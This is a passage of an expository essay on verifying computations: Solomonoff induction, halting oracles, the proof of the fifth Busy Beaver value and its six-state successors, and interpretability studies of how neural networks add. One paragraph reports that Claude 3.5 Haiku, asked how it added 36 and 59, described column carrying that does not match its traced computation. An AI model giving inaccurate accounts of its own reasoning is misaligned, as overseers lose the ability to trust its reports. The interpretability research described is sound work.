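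Suppose some predictor meets both requirements. We can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by calculating its prediction at each step and choosing a symbol it gave a probability of at most one half. If it gives 1 a probability of 0.7, the next symbol is 0. A program can run the predictor and follow this rule, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never learns it and loses at least one bit at every step. Gold's opponent defeated learners in much the same way.

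Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, tried to avoid this by weakening the second requirement. The probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to whole sequences are semi-computable, meaning a program can produce increasingly close lower bounds on them, with no guarantee of how close each one is. A program can list all the semi-computable candidates, and their mixture is semi-computable too.

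Sterkenburg shows that the escape fails, because a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can go up or down as the estimates of both rise. If a program could produce rising lower estimates of the predictions, we could defeat the predictor again. We would supply 1s until the estimate for another 1 passed one half, insert a 0, and repeat forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give every inserted 0 a probability below one half. Putnam's original argument also works against predictors that can consult a halting box, and similar arguments work at higher levels, much as Dai found that stronger priors only moved the problem to a higher level.

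Anyone who uses Solomonoff induction in practice has to decide when to stop improving the estimates. If a program makes that decision, the predictor is computable and fails on some computable sequence. If no program can make it, we can't really use the method. A machine that followed Solomonoff induction exactly would have to compute something uncomputable, so the artificial intelligence in Dai's story would itself be a device of the kind it says can't exist. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method is universal and that every real method needs restrictive assumptions.

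### Shipman and Vorobey in 1998

Contributors to the Foundations of Mathematics email list argued in 1998 about whether anyone could know that a halting box worked. Vorobey (1998), in *Church's thesis and complexity*, asked how we could prove that such a device always answers correctly. Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, replied that we would prove it as we do for an ordinary computer, with the help of a physical theory. If a theory passed experimental tests and implied that a certain device computes a non-computable function, we could derive that the device works. Shipman thought a record of right answers would be less satisfactory without an explanation of how the machine produced them.

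Vorobey objected that we prove algorithms correct, not devices. When Pentium processors turned out to get some divisions wrong, nobody doubted the mathematics of division. Vorobey later explained that we trust a computer because we can see it as carrying out an abstract model of computing, prove that the model computes the function, and find enough physical evidence that the device follows the model. We can't do this with a sealed halting box because we have no model of it to prove anything about.

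A theory of the kind Shipman had in mind could supply one. Leitsch and colleagues mention the mathematician Hermann Weyl's idea of machines that keep speeding up. If the first step takes a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, even an endless run is over in two seconds. An observer could then see whether the program had halted. It's easy to prove that this model solves the halting problem, but much harder to show that a physical device follows it.

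Shipman also pointed out that we believe a computer when it reports that a very large number is prime, even though nobody could check the calculation by hand. We believe it because the computer has always worked before and we have a theory of why it works.

### Chow, Shipman and Ord in 2004

The debate resumed when Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, discussed Davis's article of the same title, which had reported an argument that no finite set of measurements could verify a halting box. Chow liked the argument but worried it also proved that we can't know an ordinary computer multiplies. Everything we have seen a computer do also fits some non-computable function, much as past sums fit quus as well as addition.

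The next day Chow suggested conceding this to the sceptic. All the calculations we carry out are finite, so people can extend them to infinity in different ways as long as they agree about the finite results. On this view, the important question is whether a finite experiment can verify a result, and results that can be verified this way deserve a kind of certainty that others don't.

Shipman replied with a case in which a finite experiment might reveal something uncomputable. Suppose a physical theory implied that a measurable constant, such as the ratio of two particle masses, had digits that mathematicians could define but not compute. ZFC would settle only finitely many of the digits, so more precise measurements would reveal mathematical truths that ZFC can't prove. We would have to trust the theory and the experiment, but we already trust computers in a similar way when we accept computer-assisted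 proofs.

Chow answered with an experiment that, according to some theory, gives 1 if ZFC is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If we see a 1, we could conclude that ZFC is consistent, but a sceptic could say that ZFC is inconsistent and the result refutes the theory. Unless somebody finds a contradiction in ZFC, no experiment will settle the dispute.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2004) rejected finite verification as the standard. He imagined a machine whose halting answers people had used for 1,000 years and checked on the most powerful classical computers without finding an error. In this scenario, physics had not changed in that time and explained how the machine worked. Ord asked whether Chow would still refuse to accept the machine's answers.

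Chow would trust the box's answers to some extent, though not in the way we trust that 34 × 27 = 918. Experiment is the gold standard for judging physical theories, but we would have to judge the halting box by "silver standards".

Chow later raised the objection that ordinary computers also rely on physics that nobody has tested in every place and at every temperature. Chow answers that we interpolate. A computer that works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees will probably work at 30, and we could test it there, but it would be rash to assume that it works at 120. Chow expects that any account of a halting box would have to extend a theory into conditions that nobody could ever test.

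### What separates the box from the calculator

Ord's 1,000-year record would be a good reason to believe the box's next checkable answer. It would be weaker evidence about the rest, because the machines we managed to check would not be a random sample. Ordinary computers can settle all of them, so an ordinary program with good methods could have produced the whole record. We can test a calculator on any kind of sum it will be used for, but support for the box's answers beyond the checkable range would have to come mostly from the physical theory.

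Limiting the domain helps us verify a calculator but may not help us verify the box. There are finitely many pairs of eight-digit numbers, and long multiplication gives the right product for each. There are also finitely many 230-state machines, but one of them searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, nobody can use ZFC to prove that this machine never halts.

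A tester might settle for less than proof. *Uncomputability*, which compares uncomputable problems with Hume's problem of induction, recommends treating inquiry as a process that, like Gold's learners, converges on the truth without ever indicating that it has done so. A tester can easily do this for a calculator with unlimited memory by accepting it until it gives a wrong product and then rejecting it permanently, so that the verdict is eventually right and stays right.

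In *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, Leshem (2006) proves that no program can test a box's yes-or-no answers to halting questions so that it eventually accepts for good if every answer is right and keeps returning to rejection otherwise. Suppose such a program existed and the box answered questions in a fixed order. If all the answers are right, the program accepts at every stage from some stage *m* onwards. Any other infinite series of answers must lead to a rejection at some stage after *m*. A second program could therefore list all possible series of a given length and discard those that the first program rejects at any stage from *m* onwards. As the length increases, the remaining series eventually agree on the first answer, then on the second, and so on. These answers are the right ones, so the second program would solve the halting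 problem, which no program can do.

The proof works only if the number of possible answers is limited. It wouldn't apply to a box that printed the exact number of steps with every "it halts", because a program can't list infinitely many possible answers. Every mistake by such a box would show up in some run, and a tester could accept the box until a mistake appeared, as with the calculator. But no program could calculate how long that run would take, whereas anyone can work out in advance how long checking a product will take.

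## How special-case methods solved the fifth Busy Beaver problem

S(*n*) is the most steps that a halting *n*-state machine can take from a blank tape. No program can compute it for every *n*, but people have found its value for several *n*. The problem comes from the Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 to give simple examples of uncomputable functions.

No program can calculate S(*n*) for every *n*, because running any *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps would then show whether it ever halts. Mathematicians have still found five values: S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870.

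Experts doubted that the list would reach the fifth value. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady solved it 20 years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the champion.

In 2020 Scott Aaronson conjectured that no better machine existed, because nobody had found one in 30 years. The conjecture was right, but the same reasoning would have failed for six states. According to the bbchallenge wiki, a 6-state record of about 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps stood for almost 12 years. In May 2022 searchers found several machines that beat it, one of which runs for more steps than a power tower of fifteen 10s.

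### Listing the machines

Proving that S(5) = 47,176,870 required showing that every 5-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. A 5-state machine has a rule for each of the ten combinations of state and symbol. Each rule can take 21 forms, counting a missing rule as one, so there are 21<sup>10</sup> possible machines.

Blanchard and colleagues shortened this list with a method that Brady devised in the 1960s. The method starts with a machine that has no rules and runs it until it needs one. It then makes a copy of the machine for each form the missing rule could take, and repeats the process with each copy. If a copy never halts, its other missing rules make no difference, so it represents every machine that could be made by filling them in. The method also counts machines as one if they are mirror images or differ only in the names of their states.

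| States | S(*n*) | Possible machines | Machines left to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6,561 | 61 |
| 3 | 21 | 4,826,809 | 5,417 |
| 4 | 107 | about 7 billion | 858,909 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | about 16.7 trillion | 181,385,789 |

The method requires deciding whether each machine halts before continuing, so the group learned the exact length of the list only by completing the proof.

### The sequence of deciders

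Each machine on the list goes through a sequence of deciders, the programs that may answer "unknown", until one gives a definite answer. The order below is slightly simplified.

| Method | How it settles a machine | Machines settled |
|---|---|---|
| Loop decider | sees it halt, or finds steps that must repeat forever | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | tracks which short stretches of tape can occur | 6,005,142 |
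| Repeated Word List | describes the tape as blocks of repeated strings | 6,577 |
| Finite Automata Reduction | describes the possible tapes with a finite automaton | 23 |
| Weighted Finite Automata Reduction | uses an automaton that also keeps a tally | 17 |
| Long simulation | runs it until it halts | 183 |
| Individual proofs | a separate argument for each machine | 13 |
| Reduction | converts it to a machine already settled | 24 |

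The four deciders after the first all search for a set of configurations, where a configuration consists of the machine's state, head position and tape contents. The set must include the starting configuration and whatever follows from any of its members, and it must not include a configuration in which the machine halts. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The set can be much larger than the collection of configurations the machine actually visits, which often makes it easier to describe. Dijkstra's proof about remainders similarly relied on a condition that stays true after every round.

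The first two deciders settled all but 6,837 of the machines. If someone had tested them on 1,000 machines chosen at random from the list, the two deciders would have had a 96% chance of settling every one. The tester might then have concluded that two methods were enough.

### How the loop decider works

The loop decider recognises machines that return to an earlier configuration, as well as a very common kind that repeats the same steps while moving along the tape. At each step, it needs to record only the machine's state, the symbol it reads and the position of its head.

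The decider runs the machine for a set number of steps and looks for a series of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head is at the same position at the start of both occurrences, the machine is in a loop and will never halt. It will also never halt if the head has moved but was at the same end of the visited tape, left or right, at the start of both occurrences.

For example, one machine that Blanchard and colleagues illustrate begins an eight-step cycle after 13 steps. It starts the cycle in state D, reading a 0 at position 1, the farthest right it has been. Eight steps later it is in state D again, reading a 0 at position 3, which is now the farthest right it has been. It then repeats the same eight states and symbols.

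Two matching rounds are enough because every cell the machine reads in the third round is either blank, because it is beyond the visited tape, or one the machine visited in the second round. The second round depended on blank cells and the first round in the same way. Since the first two rounds were identical, the machine reads the same symbols in the third round as in the second, only further along the tape. The same is true of every later round.

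If the decider finds no such pair of rounds within its step limit, it answers "unknown", because the machine could still start looping later.

### The last thirteen machines

One of the 13 machines that needed individual proofs, Skelet #1, does loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps of chaotic behaviour. It is named after the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, whose 2003 program left 43 machines unsettled. The loop decider would eventually give the right answer, but at 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second that would take more than 10<sup>26</sup> years. Another of the 13, Skelet #17, needed its own research article and almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

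The project began in 2022 as an open online collaboration, and most of its contributors had no academic post. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys combined the existing work with several new methods in a single Coq proof. Coq generates the list of machines and runs the deciders itself, so it checks both that the list is complete and that each answer is right. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

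The resulting collection of special-case methods is correct on its entire finite domain. Three deciders can settle every 4-state machine, and only two machines need the third. Settling the 5-state machines required two more deciders and the 13 individual proofs.

### Six states and Antihydra

Shortening the list of 6-state machines in the same way leaves about 33 billion. According to the bbchallenge wiki, 1,303 machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if we count each set of equivalent machines once. An informal count gave 998 instead of 1,303.

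Running the old methods for longer has done little to shorten the list. One contributor gave an existing program higher limits and settled 11 of 2,728 machines, whereas a new version of Finite Automata Reduction settled 113 of 1,534 on its first use. AI has played a growing part, especially with the last thousand or so machines, by helping contributors, solving some machines automatically and turning arguments into computer-checked proofs.

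Some of the undecided machines are Cryptids, the project's name for machines whose halting seems to depend on a hard mathematical problem. The best known is Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8. To get each next number, we multiply the current one by 3, subtract 1 if the result is odd, and then halve it. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, 1,021, 1,531. Antihydra halts if the sequence ever reaches a point where it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Of these first 14 numbers, eight are even and six are odd.

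We can track this with a balance that starts at zero, goes up by 2 for each even number and goes down by 1 for each odd number. Antihydra halts if the balance ever drops below zero. After the 14 numbers above, the balance is 10.

Suppose each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others. Let *p* be the probability that the balance ever falls to 1 below its present level. It falls by 1 immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by 1 three times, so *p* = 1/2 + *p*³/2. The relevant solution is *p* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and the probability of ever falling by *k* is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Blanchard and colleagues use a *k* of 1,073,720,885, so under this assumption the probability that Antihydra ever halts is about 4.84 × 10<sup>−224,394,395</sup>.

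This is a strong reason to expect that Antihydra never halts, but it isn't a proof. The starting number 8 determines all the later numbers, so they aren't random like coin tosses, and nobody has proved that they can't include an enormous run of odd numbers. Such probabilistic models can also be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues mention some that gave a 100% probability of halting to machines that provably never halt. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about a sequence in which we halve each even number, and triple each odd number and add 1.

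Other Cryptids are obstacles too. Similar arguments suggest that some of them do halt, and that one has a 3/5 chance of running forever. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about the earlier predictions, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

### Values that set theory can't prove

Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* states that any fixed set of axioms can prove only finitely many Busy Beaver values, so even a complete search through all the proofs in a formal theory would eventually stop producing new ones.

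If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(230), because one 230-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts only if it finds one. If ZFC could prove the value of S(230), it could also prove, by a finite calculation, that this machine is still running after that many steps. ZFC would then have proved that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The same applies to every larger number of states, because we can add unused states to the machine.

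The real limit may be much lower. Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't prove the value of S(20), and that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can't prove the value of S(10). A stronger theory could prove more values, but it would have a limit too.

### Can people always solve the next case?

Bringsjord, Kellett, Shilliday and colleagues (2006), in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem*, use this problem to argue that people can do things no Turing machine can. They call their argument "formidable, not conclusive". It concerns Σ(*n*), the largest number of 1s that a halting *n*-state machine can leave on its tape. No program can compute Σ(*n*) for every *n* either.

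Hertel's (2020) crucial premise in *Hypercomputing Minds* is that if the human mind can compute Σ(*n*), it can "eventually compute" Σ(*n* + 1). People have computed Σ(1), so the premise implies that they can eventually compute Σ(2), Σ(3) and every later value. No Turing machine can produce all of these values, so if the premise is true, the human mind is not a Turing machine.

In *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem*, a master's thesis that Bringsjord supervised, Kellett (2005) defends the idea by attempting the five-state problem. The thesis uses a variant in which each rule either writes a symbol or moves the head, but not both, so its Σ(5) differs from the one settled in 2024. Kellett's programs left 98 machines undecided. Kellett sorted 85 of them into known types of endless behaviour and judged the remaining 13 from their printed steps, without formal proofs.

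One of the 13 machines sweeps back and forth, pushing the ends of the written tape outwards. After looking at 300 steps, Kellett was sure the pattern would go on forever. Kellett argues that people can be certain of such a pattern long before they can write a proof, so they must be using a kind of visual reasoning that no Turing machine can do.

The delay between certainty and proof doesn't establish this, because a program can also recognise a pattern quickly and construct a proof later. Visual judgements can be right. Brady examined the last 4-state machines on "voluminous printouts" in 1983, and Coq has since confirmed his value for S(4). But nobody could have seen from 300 steps that Skelet #1 would eventually loop. The RPI project's web page, *The Busy Beaver Problem*, shaded explicitly confirmed values differently from those in which the researchers had only "relative confidence".

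### Penrose's argument

Kellett also relies on an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose. Suppose a program A contains every method people have for showing that computations never stop. Given a program and an input, A stops only if that program never stops on that input. We number all programs that take one number as input, then write a new program that takes a number *n* and runs A on program *n* and input *n*. The new program has its own number, *k*.

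If program *k* stopped on input *k*, A would stop too. But A stops only when program *k* never stops on *k*, which is a contradiction, so program *k* never stops on *k*. A can't show this, because it would have to stop to do so. We therefore seem to know something that A can't establish, even though A was supposed to contain all our methods.

Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen objected that Penrose treats A, which needs two inputs, as a program that needs only one. Kellett fixes this by adding a program that copies its single input before running A. A larger problem remains, because we can know that program *k* never stops only if we know that A never makes a mistake. If A contained all our methods, we would have to know that those methods never lead us into error.

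The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a similar objection to an earlier argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas's argument fails if we can't establish that human minds are consistent. Penrose's reasoning therefore doesn't rule out a program that contains all our methods but that we can't show is reliable. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) notes that there is no generally accepted proof that any aspect of thinking is uncomputable.

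### A fixed method and an ability to invent methods

The later record gives little support to the step from *n* to *n* + 1. Kellett quotes a draft of the 2006 paper, which predicted that programs would soon settle the 98 machines and that six states would follow, and said there was no reason why the work couldn't continue to seven, eight "and beyond". In Radó's original version, the step from four states to five took 41 years, and the step to six was still incomplete at the end of October 2026. Because the premise specifies only "eventually", neither this delay nor a longer one could count against it.

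The successes don't show that people exceed Turing machines either. A program that checked all possible Coq proofs in order of length would eventually find one that establishes S(5), because we know such a proof exists. It would be hopelessly slow, but the argument is about what Turing machines can do in principle. The same program could also find the first four values and would fail at some later one, so we would expect five successes even from a system with a limit.

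Hertel presents progress on the five-state problem as further evidence for the argument. Known methods had left 1,676,482 machines undecided, and Hertel's method settled 1,468,620 of them. It represents the tape as two numbers, searches for a pattern in how they change and proves by induction that the pattern continues. But a program carries out these proofs, so their success is evidence of what Turing machines can do.

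A defender of the argument can reply that people are not tied to one method. When the existing deciders failed, contributors invented others, which is good evidence that people can invent new methods. Mathematicians can also adopt new axioms. The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a fixed program that settles every case, but it doesn't establish how many cases a changing group of people will settle.

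To get through every case, however, the group would need new information as well as new ways to use what it already knows. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* includes the open problem of how many extra bits of information a program needs to calculate the next value from the current one. The answer can't always be zero, because a program could then start from S(1) and calculate every value, which no program can do. It can't even be zero from some point on, because a program could store the values up to that point and calculate the rest. The group would therefore need new information endlessly, from a source that no program could replace.

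Hertel quotes a suggestion by Gödel that might seem to provide this. Gödel thought a mind has finitely many possible states at each stage of its development, but that the number could grow without limit. Growth alone isn't enough, since a Turing machine can also use more and more tape and store new methods on it as it finds them. The mind would have to grow in a way that no program could imitate, and five solved cases give no evidence of that.

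## What the inside of a neural network shows about its algorithm

A neural network, like a Turing machine, has rules that anyone with a copy can read, but nobody wrote them. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. Training sets these weights automatically, and a large network has billions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm, if any, the weights carry out.

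Researchers in this field often study addition because it has several known algorithms and its answers are easy to check. If they can find the algorithm inside a network, they can tell whether the network's correct answers come from a general procedure or from special cases.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the main network, which had one layer with 512 neurons, on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

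The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. There were so few pairs of numbers that anyone could measure the network's accuracy by testing them all. Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network to find out how it got its answers.

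They found that it adds by rotation. We can picture the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly spaced around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, and the number at 117.9 degrees is 37. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

The network does this in four steps:

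1. It replaces each number *a* with cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the coordinates for *a* and *b* into those for *a* + *b*, using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar one for the sine.
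3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this for five values of *k*, adds up the scores for each *c*, and gives the answer with the highest total.

A single circle would leave little margin for error. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. The network also uses *k* = 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4, while the right one gets 5. Since 113 is prime, a wrong answer scores less than 1 on every circle, so the algorithm would be right for all 12,769 pairs if the network carried it out exactly.

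The weights and the neurons' activity fit this account closely. The values the network first assigns to the numbers repeat in waves. Only six frequencies have noticeable strength, and five of them matter later. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activity. Step 4 accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of error that is high when the network gives the right answers little probability. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the calculation was slightly harmful.

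Because the researchers knew the frequencies, they could also track the network's internal changes during training. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. The rotation mechanism then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, though the test results stayed poor. Over the next 4,600 passes, the network lost its memorised answers and the test results suddenly improved. The likely cause is weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and so favours the mechanism that needs smaller ones. For thousands of passes, the network got all its training sums right while containing both memorised answers and a partly developed general procedure.

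The procedure is general only for the numbers from 0 to 112. The network has a separate input for each of these numbers, so it cannot be given a problem such as 113 + 5.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks also arrange numbers in circles but add them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the Clock, their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. They then made the attention step always give the two numbers equal weight. This makes it harder for the network to multiply coordinates, and it learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

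The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4, and 7 + 11 all make 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 9 to 3. Each sum has its own line, so the network finds the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

This fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and their midpoints are close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be on another.

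| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| What it does with the two points | multiplies their coordinates | averages them |
| Score for answer *c* on one circle | cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) | the same, times the size of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |
| Similarity of the effects of adjusting either number's point | 33% | 99% |

Researchers can distinguish the two algorithms by the scores behind a network's answers, but not by the answers alone. On one of the Pizza network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock could have taken 75% as good support for it, which is another example of the bad-lot problem. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither algorithm, and some that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

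Neither study explained how the layer of neurons turns its inputs into its outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs but not the step between them. Zhong and colleagues had checked that step by running the network on every possible input.

Yip and colleagues found that the neurons in Pizza networks approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles double the angle of the midpoint, which gives the angle of the sum. They also found that the scores of some supposed Pizza networks look more like the Clock's because these networks have additional circles with twice the frequency, which compensate where the Pizza is weak.

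### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation that accounts for 95% of a network's scores might still miss rare errors. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a way to turn such explanations into proofs that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers on a task simpler than addition, finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

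The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by 1, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The proof works by calculating how strongly this mechanism favours the right answer and assuming that everything else in the network does as much harm as possible. If the right answer still scores highest for a list of numbers, the network must get that list right.

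| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's division into three parts | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how the parts work | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs need much less computation but guarantee less. The unexplained parts did little harm in practice, but nobody knew how their small errors would combine, so the proof had to assume the worst at every stage. Some of the 102 proof methods that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed almost nothing. In general, better explanations gave stronger guarantees, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for measuring how accurate and simple an explanation is.

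For lists of four numbers, trying every input is still possible and gives the best result. For lists of ten, there would be more than 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, so only a proof based on the mechanism would be practical. Yip and colleagues applied the same approach to modular addition. They proved limits on the error of the layer of neurons without trying every pair, and the work required was proportional to the number of weights.

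None of these proofs covers an unlimited domain, because each network accepts only finitely many inputs. The controllers that Papazov and colleagues extracted from their networks do add numbers of any length. The proof for them shows that an explanation also has to identify a step the network can repeat and establish that each repetition leaves everything ready for the next.

### Changing the inside to test an explanation

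Researchers can test a proposed algorithm by changing part of a network, which they call an intervention, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the network uses that algorithm. The simplest kind removes a part, as Nanda and colleagues did with their frequencies. If the answers get worse, the part matters, but this doesn't show what the part represents.

Transferring a value from one calculation to another is a more specific test. Suppose we think a network adds by carrying, and that one group of its neurons stores the carry from the ones column. We run the network on 28 + 15, where the carry is 1, and record the activity of that group. We then run it on 41 + 32, where there is no carry, and replace the group's activity with what we recorded. If we are right, the network should now answer 83 instead of 73. If the network looks up its answers, it has no carry to transfer,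 and we have no reason to expect 83.

The share of such transfers that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 100% on every possible transfer means the network and the algorithm respond identically, but there are usually too many transfers to try, so researchers test a random sample. This brings back the problem of finite tests, though these tests are better because they can put the network in states that no ordinary question would, such as adding 41 and 32 with a carry from the ones column.

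### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four such models, with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer without writing out any working, and every number was short enough to be a single token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text.

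Researchers focused on Llama3-8B, a model from Meta. By replacing the activity of one part at a time with its activity on another problem, they found a set of parts that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. Within this set, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of that performance.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the result has a certain remainder. For an addition problem, a rule that favours sums in the nineties and another that favours sums ending in 5 would together favour 95. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like these.

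Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. On problems the rule applied to, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Early versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, already worked this way.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and Llama3.1-8B, which is closely related to another model in that earlier study. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines position along a line with position on circles that repeat every 2,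 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, for example, gives its last digit.

In GPT-J, attention brings together the helices for the two numbers, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark recognise this as a form of the Clock. To check that the model uses the helix, they changed the first number in an addition problem, then replaced the model's internal values for the new number with a helix fitted to the original number. This moved the scores towards the original answer 86% as far as inserting the model's own values for the original number did.

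Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a single sum, 36 + 59, through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and finds two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the estimate and the final digit give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That doesn't match the computation they had traced. A model can learn from text how people explain a sum without using that method itself, so its explanation is poor evidence of its algorithm.

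These findings are largely compatible. A neuron sensitive to position along the helix would respond to sums in a certain range, and one sensitive to position on the circle of tens would respond to sums with a certain last digit. Both patterns are among those that Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics, and they roughly match the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues accept that earlier work found wave patterns in models' representations of numbers, but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism.

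The remaining disagreement is about whether the neurons carry out the steps of one procedure or apply many separate rules. The models' errors are evidence against their carrying out the Clock exactly. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark did their replacement experiments only on sums the model got right, so they explain correct answers but not GPT-J's 1,950 errors. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, which a general method for addition wouldn't need.

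Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B's errors. They found that slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to the others, although they had expected too few to apply. The rules gave less total support to the right answer on the problems it got wrong. If a model combines many approximate rules to produce an answer, there is no boundary where the method stops working, so a tester has to measure accuracy on each kind of problem separately.

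All of these experiments use numbers short enough to fit in a single token. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found that transformers trained on longer numbers handle the digits in parallel and use different algorithms for different digit positions. A language model can also write out column addition step by step. It then needs its internal method only for single columns, much as the person with Levesque's pamphlet needs only the sums of single digits. A model could therefore follow a general algorithm in its written output while using a bag of heuristics to compute each step.

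### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for all the explanations of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. This is also the last digit of the two bits' sum in binary, where 1 + 1 is 10.

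There are several ways to compute the XOR of two bits. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. These methods use different intermediate results, so a researcher might hope to find out which of these results the network calculates.

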